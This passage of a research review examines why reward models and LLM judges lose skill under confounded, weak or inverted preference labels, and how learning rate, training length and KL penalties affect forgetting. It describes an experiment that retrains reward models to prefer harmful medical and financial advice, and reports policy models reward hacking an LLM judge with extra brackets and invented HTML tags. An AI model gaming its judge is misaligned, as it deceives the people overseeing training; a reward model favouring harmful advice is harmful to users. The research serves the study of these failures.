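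Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for Con-J's resistance. Training on reasons spreads the influence of biased labels over more text than the verdict alone, and Con-J has no new output layer to learn from scratch. The source of the reasons may also matter, because they came from a model that could already judge many mathematics pairs, and many of them presumably discussed the mathematical working. Con-J's resistance might not carry over to GRPO, where the judge writes new reasons at every step and these could gradually turn into praise for the format. The comparison with the scalar model is also uneven, because the scalar model's batches were about five times as large at the same learning rate.

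Some evidence suggests that a judge's reasons can fail to support its verdicts even when it is trained on ordinary labels. As the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 50,000, GPT-4o rated Con-J's reasons as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. On a question about how much line soldiers must lay on each of the last two days, Con-J chose the right answer, 475 meters, but described the wrong answer, 700 meters, as accurate in its reasons. Lai and colleagues saw a similar problem in RRM-32B, which gave unsound reasons for 62.4% of its right verdicts on the PPE-Preference benchmark.

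Another of Con-J's examples is mislabeled. The task was to find the date 30 days before August 12, 2021. Con-J correctly chose July 13, but the preferred answer in the label was July 12, so the verdict counts as an error.

Very little data is enough to teach a reward model a format preference. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% by adding pairs that favored lists, equal to 0.7% of the training data. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The answers in these tests were otherwise identical, so even a slight preference could decide which one the model chose, and the results don't show that format outweighed quality.

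### Learning the exceptions one at a time

Human preference data usually includes some pairs that contradict a shortcut, such as a pair in which people preferred the shorter answer to the longer one. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simple network, these counterexamples help the intended feature grow. A large network can instead memorize the label of each exception and continue to use the shortcut everywhere else.

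Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found evidence that reward models do this. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 25 different subsets of the same data, so that each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from 5. For each pair, they calculated

memorization = average probability of the human choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was held out

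If a model gave the answer the human chose a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.30 after training without it, the memorization score would be 0.65. They computed this score for 57,900 pairs from the PRISM dataset and 137,000 from the Community dataset, then looked for features of the answers that predicted it.

On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favor longer, more complex and more compliant answers. When people had preferred a simpler answer or a refusal, the models often got the pair right only if it had been in the training data. They seem to have learned little from these exceptions about when a short answer or a refusal is better. If so, counterexamples protect a judge's skill less than the simple network suggests, and accuracy on the training data can make a judge look less biased than it is.

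The reward models also picked up features of the data collection process. PRISM has answers from 21 language models, and which model wrote an answer was the strongest predictor of memorization. The reward models had learned to favor the style of some language models, and they memorized cases where people disagreed. In Community, accuracy on unseen pairs was much lower for users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and their English and choice of topics were much like everyone else's.

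Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models mostly memorized pairs on which people had a strong preference. They argue that a good reward model would do the opposite, using general rules for obvious cases and memorizing the difficult ones. The finding is less surprising for PRISM, where the training objective used the strength of each preference. For Community, they had to infer the strength from other users' ratings, and they still found the same pattern.

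These are associations between features and scores, and each pair was held out only five times, so the individual scores are noisy. A smaller experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. The results show how a shortcut can persist despite contrary evidence, but not whether it displaces an existing skill, because the models, as in most work on scalar reward models, started with no judging skill.

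### Labels from a weaker model

Labels from a weaker model resemble confounded labels because the weaker model's errors follow patterns that another model can learn. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on half of a preference dataset and used it to label the other half. They trained a larger model on those labels and tested it on the same dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness.

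The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. The small model has 1 billion parameters and the others have 8 billion.

| Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that wrote the labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large model, small model's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
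| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The large model trained on the small model's labels did better than the small model on all three datasets. It did worse than a model of its own size trained on the original labels, by 3.6 points on HelpSteer3, 6.6 on Anthropic Helpful and 4.8 on UltraFeedback.

The average over all the datasets and both model families suggests a smaller effect. On unfamiliar datasets, the large models trained on weak labels scored 6.37 points below models trained on the original labels of those same datasets. Models trained on the original labels of a different dataset scored 5.22 points below that same baseline, so most of the shortfall came from the change of dataset and the weak labels added only 1.15 points. An experiment on a confounded judge would need the same comparison, with a second judge trained on sound labels for the same prompts.

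Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the model's internal features toward the peculiarities of one dataset. When they compared the trained models with the original language model, the features had changed most in the middle and final layers. Their remedy, Representation Anchoring, adds a penalty for such changes:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the original activations

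The penalty applies to the final layer and to the tokens of the two answers. With λ set to 0.0001, weak labels lowered scores on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 0.23 points, down from 1.15. Higher values of λ kept the features closer to the original ones but lowered accuracy, so some change in the features was useful.

There is also some evidence that the features were worse without anchoring. Le and colleagues froze the trained Llama models and trained a probe on each, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. The probe was more accurate on the anchored model, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. If the weak labels had only changed how the output layer weighted the features, the probes should have done equally well. However, the comparison did not include the original language model, so the unanchored model may have lost useful information, or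 the anchored one may have learned more.

Other ways of limiting change also helped in the HelpSteer3 experiment with Llama. Stopping training early gave 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful and 70.2% on UltraFeedback. Penalizing changes to the weights gave 57.1% and 72.9%, which beat anchoring only on UltraFeedback. Anchoring can also fail. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the smaller model that wrote its labels. Training on the original labels gave only a slightly better score, 58.4%, so the labels were not the main problem in that case.

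### Labels that favor harmful advice

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) retrained two reward models that did have a skill to lose. The Skywork models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, had already learned from 26 million curated preference pairs. The new training data was 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, each with a sound response and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful one labeled as preferred. In one pair, a two-year-old has had a first seizure during a fever. The sound response tells the parent to have a doctor see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush.

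The two responses in each pair were similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded, so there was no obvious shortcut. These labels are inverted rather than confounded.

Both models came to prefer harmful advice well beyond the subject they had trained on. Before retraining, the Llama reward model never preferred the harmful response in 799 test pairs written by a different language model. After one pass over the medical pairs, it preferred the harmful response in 86.0% of the pairs from seven other areas, including law, careers and computer security. After training on the financial pairs, the figure was 97.3%.

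Puri and Prakash also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the label favored the more polite one. The control preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs. They compared the models' internal states and found one change in all of the retrained reward models and another only in those trained with harmful labels.

The activation at the last token is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The output layer is another arrow, and the score is

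score = length of activation × length of output layer × cosine of the angle between them

The score is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above. Retraining barely changed the output layer or the lengths of the activations, so the scores changed because the angles did. The table shows this for the Llama model, with scores calculated from its average activations.

| Llama reward model | Angle for sound advice | Angle for harmful advice | Score for sound advice | Score for harmful advice | Harmful advice preferred |
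|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 | 0% |
| After politeness training | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 | 9.5% |
| After harmful medical training | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 | 87.6% |

In all the retrained reward models, the scores for sound and harmful advice moved closer together. The angles for the two kinds of advice were originally almost 15° apart, but after retraining both were close to 90°, where the score is zero. In the control, the average lead of sound advice fell from 37 points to 3. Harmful labels can't be the reason for this compression, because politeness training caused it too.

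The second change is a small rotation, which happened only with harmful labels. In the control, the angles stayed in the right order, 1.2° apart, but harmful medical training left them about 1° apart in the wrong order. Without compression, reversing the model's preference would have required a rotation of about 15°, but with the angles so close together, a few degrees were enough.

The timing fits this account. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the Llama model had lost about 70% of the original separation but still preferred the sound advice in more than 90% of pairs, and the reversal came later. Puri and Prakash don't claim that compression is necessary for a reversal, but they suggest testing whether it is by retraining a model while forcing it to keep its original separation.

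Compression made the control's leads smaller, and the leads also became less consistent. Shrinking every lead by the same factor would have been harmless, because the order of the scores would have stayed the same. But the average lead fell from about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the leads before retraining to about 1.3 times afterward. If the leads follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.3 means that about 9% of the verdicts are wrong, close to the 9.5% that Puri and Prakash observed.

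The control is probably the most relevant part of the experiment for confounded judges. Its labels followed politeness, but the polite responses were also 29% longer on average, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the other responses did. After training on one thousand such pairs, a capable reward model was right about harmful advice 90.5% of the time, but it separated good and bad responses much less. When Puri and Prakash retrained all the weights, instead of training only the small added matrices used in the main experiment, accuracy fell to 80.6%.

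Some of those errors could come from the new surface preference, because the control had come to favor cautious wording more and the harmful test responses contained more of it. If so, surface features outweighed part of the skill, though the experiment can't show how much.

Reversing the model's verdicts would make it a good judge of these pairs again, so training reversed its preference without erasing its skill. Its other skills declined much less. On RewardBench 2, the Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after financial training and to 78.5% after medical training. Accuracy on precise instructions fell most, by 9.7 and 11.9 points. Safety accuracy fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points but did not reverse. Puri and Prakash give no RewardBench 2 accuracy for the control, so it is unclear how much of this decline came from harmful labels and how much from narrow training in general.

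An overall benchmark score would not have revealed the problem, because both retrained Llama models still scored higher than the original Qwen reward model, which scored 77.9%.

Generative judges might be less vulnerable. Puri and Prakash applied DPO with the same pairs to the ordinary language models behind the two reward models. The Llama model's preference for harmful responses rose from 24.8% to between 66.8% and 71.2%, and the Qwen model's rose from 22.5% to about 30%. DPO also moved the activations for sound and harmful responses further apart, so compression may occur only with certain training methods. But the percentages measure how probable each response was as text, so they don't show what verdict the models would give if asked to compare the two.

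### Shortcuts in models that answer questions

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT, DPO and KTO on faulty data, but the models were trained to answer questions, not to judge answers. KTO learns from answers marked good or bad individually instead of in pairs. Either 10% or 90% of the training data contained a spurious pattern. The table shows how accuracy changed when that share rose from 10% to 90%, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

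| Pattern in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right answers contain a common word, such as "the" | 55.1% to 56.7% | 77.5% to 78.1% | 80.2% to 80.7% |
| Mathematics: right answers are always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% to 64.3% | 78.7% to 77.9% | 80.0% to 75.1% |
| Reading: right answers contain a date | 39.9% to 42.3% | 31.1% to 30.2% | 30.4% to 31.7% |
| Reading: the preferred reply is always "no answer" | 46.5% to 10.8% | 30.9% to 28.4% | 30.7% to 20.0% |

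Whether the pattern was compatible with a right answer mattered more than how common it was. A model can learn to include the word "the" without losing accuracy, because a solution containing it can still be correct, but a model that learns to reply "no answer" can't also give the right one. Aligned and opposed preference data differ in the same way. The worst results also varied with model size. With KTO, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in the "no answer" experiment fell from 29.7% to 6.9%, while the largest model's fell only from 34.1% to 31.2%.

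SFT had the largest drop, but it ran for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO and KTO each ran for one pass, at 0.000003 and 0.000005. The larger drop could therefore come from the extra passes and higher learning rate. The model may also still have the skill but not show it. Blocking the reply "no answer", much as Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", would be a simple way to test this.

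### The evidence side by side

Con-J and the Skywork models could already judge before they received faulty labels, so their rows in the table bear most directly on forgetting.

| Study | Training method | Kind of judge | Fault in the labels | General test | Effect on the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Supervised | Reward model | Random errors | RewardBench and RM-Bench | Fell, by 8.6 points on RewardBench with half the labels random |
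| Ye and colleagues | DPO for Con-J, supervised for the scalar model | Generative and scalar | Format or length agrees with correctness | Unaltered mathematics pairs only | Probably outweighed, and less so with written reasons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Supervised | Scalar | Labels follow format in otherwise identical answers | None for the planted bias | Shortcut learned, effect on the skill unknown |
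| Verhoeven and colleagues | Supervised | Scalar | Shortcuts already present in human preferences | Held-out pairs from the same datasets | Outweighed on many pairs that contradict a shortcut |
| Le and colleagues | Supervised | Scalar | Errors of a weaker model | Other preference datasets | Fell, by 1.15 points on average compared with original labels |
| Puri and Prakash | Supervised | Scalar, already trained | Harmful advice preferred | RewardBench 2 | Inverted on advice, and fell by 3.1 to 5.3 points overall |
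| Shuieh and colleagues | SFT, DPO and KTO | None, since the models answer questions | Surface patterns or a narrow range of answers | Wider tests of the same tasks | Mostly unchanged, but fell sharply in some runs that rewarded "no answer" |

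## Learning rate, training length and distance from the starting model

A judge can get worse because its labels are faulty, or because its developers set the learning rate too high or trained it for too many steps. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the network's weights, and the number of steps determines how many updates there are. Either setting can damage a model even when the labels are good, and developers can change both without collecting new data, so these settings are the first things to check when a trained judge loses skill.

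Learning rate and training length also complicate comparisons between training methods. In experiments by Shuieh and colleagues, the method with the largest drop in accuracy also had the highest learning rate and the most passes over the training data. To separate the effect of a method from the effect of its settings, researchers have to try many learning rates with each method, or find a measurement that predicts forgetting across all the methods and rates.

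### Distance as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task they trained many models on the same prompts, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. Learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for supervised training and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming.

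At the best trade-offs each method could reach, reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. Supervised training reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old skills, most sharply with mathematics. The learning rates for reinforcement learning were 10 to 50 times those of J4R, Think-J and TIR-Judge, so the result doesn't depend on small learning rates.

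To look for the cause, they built a much smaller task, which gave them about 500 runs for each training method, counting checkpoints from partway through training. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on those pictures.

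One quantity predicted forgetting under both training methods. It is the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, averaged over inputs from the new task:

KL(start ‖ trained) = sum over outputs of start(y) × ln(start(y) / trained(y))

Here start(y) and trained(y) are the probabilities that the starting and trained models give to output y. The result is zero if the models agree, and grows as the trained model assigns less probability to outputs that were likely under the starting model. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

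A simple curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same divergence with the two models swapped explained 93%, while the total change in the weights explained only 34%. In the language models the curve explained 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to measurement noise. A developer can calculate this divergence without any data from the old tasks, so it would be a convenient warning sign if its relationship with forgetting holds for judges.

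### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains a model on outputs the model has just sampled. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on a pair by checking the working 60% of the time and by some unusual route 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 30%. If the trainer keeps only the rewarded outputs, 86% of them check the working and 14% take the unusual route. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that always earn the reward, the resulting distribution is the closest to the judge's current one. Here it is 0.36 nats away, whereas supervised training on texts that always take the unusual route would aim for a distribution 2.30 nats away.

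Reinforcement learning repeats this process, sampling again after each small update. Under simplifying assumptions, it provably ends at the policy closest to the starting model among those that the network can represent and that always earn reward. Neural networks generally violate one of these assumptions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training by making wrong outputs less likely. To find out which difference mattered, an experiment compared an on-policy method that ignored wrong outputs with an offline method that used them. On the chemistry questions, the on-policy method behaved like GRPO and the offline method behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the difference that mattered was the source of the outputs.

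Their most informative control used the digit task, which is simple enough that they could calculate which set of correct answers was closest to what the network already did. Supervised training on those answers preserved more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The distribution a model learns therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

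Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised training still caused a lot of forgetting when the model's correct answers were sampled only once, before training. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially. This suggests that supervised training on a judge's own recent reasoning might be nearly as safe as reinforcement learning.

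### How far the pattern extends

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on identical data. It trains models to predict what will happen after an action in two environments, one where the model handles household objects through text commands and one where it deals with customer service problems. The fine-tuned version learned the recorded outcomes directly, while the GRPO version reasoned before predicting and was rewarded for predictions close in meaning to the real outcome.

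In the household training, supervised fine-tuning lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test by 10.1 points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by 2.4 points. The average losses over six benchmarks were 4.9 and 1.9 points, respectively. A newer 8-billion-parameter model trained on customer service lost only 1.3 and 0.5 points. As in the comparison of image judges, only the reinforcement learning version was trained to write out its reasoning, so the training algorithm may not explain all of the difference.

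Reinforcement learning also changed fewer of the weights, which the paper links to the smaller loss. That link is doubtful because Shenfeld and colleagues found that such sparse changes came from the low-precision number format used in training, which rounds very small updates away. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can cause substantial forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting of the earlier tasks. They argue that forgetting looked milder in previous studies because the tasks were too similar to one another, or old enough for the models to have seen related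 data in pretraining. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot models trained by reinforcement learning, but only when it was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Removing any one of the three caused catastrophic forgetting.

The divergence may also predict forgetting only partly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after both kinds of training on science questions. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its original circuits but learned the task more slowly. Divergence in the outputs did not fully predict forgetting.

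A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training only if the model can represent the old skill and the new task separately. The simulation represented them as two peaks in a probability distribution. When the model could form only one peak, it had to abandon the old one, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training. When it could form two, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other largely in place. A judge may be able to keep separate behaviors for different kinds of prompt, but when length and quality favor different responses in a pair, it has to follow one or the other.

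### What the learning rate changes

Two models can fit their training data equally well and still differ in how much they have forgotten. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter language models at a range of learning rates. They used supervised training on the preferred responses from a human preference dataset, and continued until each model overfitted or reached 30,000 steps. They measured general skill with six multiple-choice tests.

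Every model lost some general skill. At the same training loss, models trained at higher learning rates had lost more, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the starting model. The reason seems to be that larger steps cause more drift for the same improvement in fit. Feature drift grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, but the improvement in fit grew more slowly. For example, if doubling the rate doubles the drift but improves the fit by only 1.5 times as much, reaching the same fit takes a third more drift.

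Much of the difference appeared early, with the features moving quickly in the first steps and more gradually afterwards. On a second dataset, most of the forgetting happened near the start. Halving a long run might therefore prevent little forgetting, while lowering the learning rate from the first step could prevent more. Later pretraining checkpoints, which were more sensitive to small weight changes, forgot more at the same high fine-tuning rate, so a rate that is safe for one judge may be too high for another.

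In Chen and colleagues' supervised runs, lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the model was less accurate on the new task, even after ten passes over the data.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tried to avoid this cost by changing the rate during training. They prove that for sufficiently small steps, the increase in old-task loss from one step is at most a constant times

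learning rate × √(current training loss)

A fixed rate is therefore riskiest when the loss is high, which is usually at the start. Their schedule, FINCH, divides a base rate by the square root of the recent average loss and caps the result at 0.00005, so the rate starts low and rises as the model learns. They compared it with standard supervised fine-tuning at six rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. One task was learning facts about 200 invented authors.

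| Training on invented authors | Qwen3-4B, new task | Qwen3-4B, change on general benchmarks | Llama-3-8B, new task | Llama-3-8B, change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Standard with a small rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

One of their extra tests, HaluEval, is a judging task in which the model sees a correct answer and one containing invented information, and has to identify the invented one. Learning about the authors lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 9.8 points with standard training, but raised it by 3.3 points with FINCH. The training did not involve judging, so this is direct evidence that training settings alone can change how much judging ability a model appears to lose. The pattern was less consistent when the new task was chemistry or Galician.

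### KL penalties and reference resets

A KL penalty is meant to limit the distance directly by subtracting reward as the model moves away from its starting point. With sound rewards, it seems to do little to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues got similar results from GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports no large drop in performance without the penalty. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty slowed learning of the new tasks and did not prevent forgetting of the old ones.

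Luo and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the penalty measures change on the wrong inputs. GRPO calculates it on prompts from the current task, but forgetting is a change in behavior on earlier tasks. They prove a limit on the loss that uses the earlier tasks instead:

change in average reward ≤ reward range × √(output length × KL per token on the old task / 2)

Divergence on the new task can be a proxy for divergence on the old task only if the two tasks' prompts are similar enough.

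The penalty is more useful when the reward is faulty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models on grade-school mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 37.5% accuracy. When the reward came from a rule that checked the answer, the model reached about 73% with or without the penalty. When the reward came from a language model judge, accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty but rose to 55.5% with it. Models in these experiments had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The starting model is very unlikely to produce such outputs, so the penalty can discourage them.

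Over long runs, a fixed penalty can also stop useful learning. One remedy is a reference reset, in which the trainer periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current one. On a summarization task, resets raised the win rate against a reference summary by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models tested and barely changed it for the fourth. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the penalty instead did not work as well. They suggest that the extra training between resets leads the model to solutions where small changes in its weights matter less and the reward is more accurate.

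Long training without any such control can narrow a model's skill even when the reward is correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Over those last 750 steps, its accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. The decline was small, but a similar change in a judge might not show in its average score. These experiments trained models to solve problems or write text for a judge, but did not train the judge itself.

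### Why a small distance can hide a shortcut

None of these experiments tests whether the divergence predicts forgetting when preference labels follow a shortcut. The two-weight model shows how that prediction could fail. It sets the log-odds of choosing an answer to a·q + b·l, where a is the judge's reliance on quality (q) and b is its reliance on length (l).

Suppose the judge starts with a = 2 and b = 0, and training raises b to 3 without changing a. In the aligned case, where the longer answer is always the better one, the probability of choosing it rises from 88.1% to 99.3%. The divergence of the trained judge from the starting one is

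0.993 × ln(0.993 / 0.881) + 0.007 × ln(0.007 / 0.119) ≈ 0.10 nats

On pairs where the longer answer is worse, the same judge now picks the better answer only 26.9% of the time, and the divergence is about 1.01 nats. A balanced test has equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so its average divergence is about 0.55 nats, more than five times the divergence on the training data.

The size of this gap depends on how length and quality are related in training. The table gives the divergence in both directions for the same change in the judge. GRPO's penalty uses the divergence calculated over the trained model's outputs, while the law in *RL's Razor* uses the divergence calculated over the starting model's.

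| Training data | GRPO's direction, training pairs | GRPO's direction, balanced pairs | *RL's Razor*'s direction, training pairs | *RL's Razor*'s direction, balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer always better | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Longer answer better in 85% of pairs | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Length unrelated to quality | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Longer answer worse in 90% of pairs | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

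Divergence measured on the training pairs is most misleading when length and quality always agree, which is also when the labels look soundest. The judge can then adopt the length shortcut while barely changing its verdicts on those pairs. Because the starting judge already picked the longer answer 88% of the time, GRPO's divergence on them can't exceed 0.13 nats, however large b becomes. The measured distance is accurate when length and quality are unrelated, since the training pairs then resemble a balanced test.

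A developer who measures divergence only on the training pairs can underestimate how much accuracy the judge may lose. For a single verdict that earns 0 or 1, Luo and colleagues' formula limits the loss of accuracy to √(KL / 2). The 0.10 nats measured on the training pairs gives a limit of 22 points, but the actual loss is 25 points, from 88% to 63%. The balanced divergence of 0.53 nats gives a limit of 52 points, which is above the actual loss.

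Holding a at 2 simplifies the calculation, but it assumes that length is much easier to learn than quality. If both weights were equally easy to strengthen, fully aligned data would raise them together, and the judge would not get worse on the balanced test. The calculation also includes only the verdict. If a generative judge changed its written reasoning too, the divergence could be larger and the change easier to detect.

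A KL penalty of the usual size would not prevent the shortcut in this model. Chen and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under a penalty with weight β, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β). For a right-or-wrong verdict, this raises the log-odds of matching the label by 1/β. TIR-Judge's relatively high weight of 0.01 would allow an increase of 100, whereas limiting the increase to 3 would take a weight of about 0.33. Each reset of the reference model would allow another increase of 1/β. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact numbers, but not by enough to make up the difference between 0.01 and 0.33.

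This differs from the mathematics experiment, where a penalty prevented most of the damage. Models rarely produce strings of brackets in their normal output, but it is not unusual for them to choose the longer answer. Regularization that favors insensitive solutions may not help either. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could lead a model to a wrong solution if the faulty reward is stable there, and consistently preferring longer answers could be such a solution.

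Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the starting model, but this only partly protects a judge's ability to evaluate. With aligned labels, a judge can earn every reward by continuing to assess quality and making fewer mistakes, which may well be the nearest solution. If length and quality are unrelated in the training data, assessing quality matches only half the labels, so even the nearest solution that matches them all has to follow length.

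### What lower rates and shorter runs should do

In the two-weight model, small updates add up, so the result depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the rate and doubling the steps produces the same judge. The table shows how a judge changes as it is trained with plain reward on labels that always favor the longer answer. The longer answer is also the better one in 85% of pairs. Training is measured in arbitrary units.

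| Learning rate × steps | Quality weight a | Length weight b | Accuracy when lengths are equal | Accuracy when the longer answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 92% | 76% |
| 50 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 86% | 29% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 78% | 7% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 74% | 2% |

The shortcut comes to dominate the judge's choices long before the judge relies much less on quality. After 50 units of training, the judge has lost only 2 points on pairs of equal length, but 59 points on pairs where the longer answer is worse. Stopping there would preserve most of the judge's skill but leave it badly biased. Stopping at 20 would be much better, but a developer who tracked only agreement with the labels would have no reason to stop, because agreement would still be improving.

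A lower learning rate should be more useful for protecting the internal features that the two-weight model leaves out. Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that smaller steps disturb those features less for the same improvement in fit, which should reduce the risk of erasing a skill. But as long as length earns reward, the judge will still learn the shortcut, only later, unless training ends first.

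A schedule like FINCH could even harm the judge, because it raises the learning rate as the loss falls. A low loss shows that the judge matches the labels, but not that the labels are sound. In the 85% example, the average supervised loss would fall from 0.43 to 0.05 as b rose from 0 to 3 with a held at 2. FINCH would then nearly triple the learning rate, unless the rate reached its maximum first, while the labels were still reducing the judge's reliance on quality.

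The evidence that lower learning rates preserve general skill comes from supervised training on sound data, in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that were not being trained as judges. The evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point also comes from training with sound rewards. Nobody appears to have varied the learning rate while training a judge by reinforcement learning on confounded labels, so the prediction that a lower rate merely delays the shortcut remains untested.

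Two experiments on supervised scalar reward models give more direct evidence on training length. Le and colleagues' model did better on unfamiliar datasets when training stopped early. But in Puri and Prakash's experiment with harmful labels, most of the gap between the scores for sound and harmful advice disappeared near the start of training, before the rankings reversed. A developer watching only accuracy would probably have let training continue.

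## Whether the loss is forgetting: the arguments and what the remedies show

Suppose a judge scores ten points lower on general benchmarks after training on length-biased labels. Perhaps it forgot some of its general ability, and training on any set of pairs this narrow would have lowered its score about as much. Or perhaps it learned from the labels to prefer longer answers, and would score lower even if it had forgotten nothing. Experiments on remedies can help distinguish these explanations, because a method that only prevents forgetting should help in the first case, and a method that only weakens the preference for longer answers should help in the second.

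### The drift explanation and the rule explanation

The drift explanation attributes the loss to changes in the weights that a network's skills share. Training on one kind of preference pair moves those weights, and nothing in the data rewards the judge for staying good at other kinds of judging. The further the weights move, the more the other skills decline. On this view, sound labels would do similar harm, and confounding is incidental. Puri and Prakash's control fits this explanation, because harmless labels about politeness were enough to shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for sound and harmful advice.

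The best objection to the drift explanation is that sound labels have rarely caused such a loss. Text judges trained on narrow but sound data mostly outperformed their untrained versions, even on benchmarks that shared no prompts with the training data. But sound labels also reward the skill that the benchmarks measure, so a gain from practice could hide a loss from drift. A comparison with sound labels therefore can't settle the matter by itself.

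The rule explanation has three premises: a judge trained on confounded labels earns more reward by following length than by following quality, reinforcement learning makes rewarded verdicts more common, and general benchmarks include pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Accuracy on those pairs therefore falls even if the judge can still identify the better answer, so the drop alone does not show forgetting.

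This account only covers errors related to length, so it would not explain a decline on answers of equal length if the judge showed one. Mukherjee and Sitaram's result also counts against it, because removing the length preference from their judges' activations didn't bring the verdicts closer to the human labels. Learning the new rule may also involve unlearning the old one. In the two-weight model, labels that contradict quality eventually reduce the judge's reliance on quality, so both explanations could be partly right about the same judge.

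### How a shortcut could cause forgetting

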